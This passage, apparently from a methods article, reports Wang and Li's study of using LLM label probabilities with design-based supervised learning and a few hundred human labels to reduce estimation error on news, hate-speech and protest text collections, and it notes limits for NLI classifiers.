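Without human labels, the LLM's probabilities gave a smaller error than its bare labels in only five of the nine combinations of model and collection, but after correction with 300 to 500 human judgments they did so in all nine. Using probabilities reduced the error by 3% to 21% when Wang and Li took the LLM's output directly as the prediction, and by 1% to 4% with design-based supervised learning, which first learns from the human labels how to predict them. Design-based supervised learning had smaller errors overall and beat hand labels alone every time. Using the LLM's bare labels directly did worse than hand labels alone for all three models on the hate speech and protest collections.

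Keeping the probabilities takes no extra work, and it let Wang and Li reach the same precision with 6% to 12% fewer human judgments on the news sentences and 7% to 11% fewer on the protest reports. On hate speech, the reduction was between zero and 6%. In several cases the uncorrected LLM output was closer to the truth than any corrected estimate, but an analyst couldn't know this without the human labels.

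Wang and Li did not test entailment labels or NLI classifiers. A classifier's three probabilities could serve as the prediction in the same way, but they help only if they vary with the labels people would give. In Brackin's search of privacy policies, hundreds of false contradictions scored above 0.95, so the probabilities would add little to the classifier's labels there.
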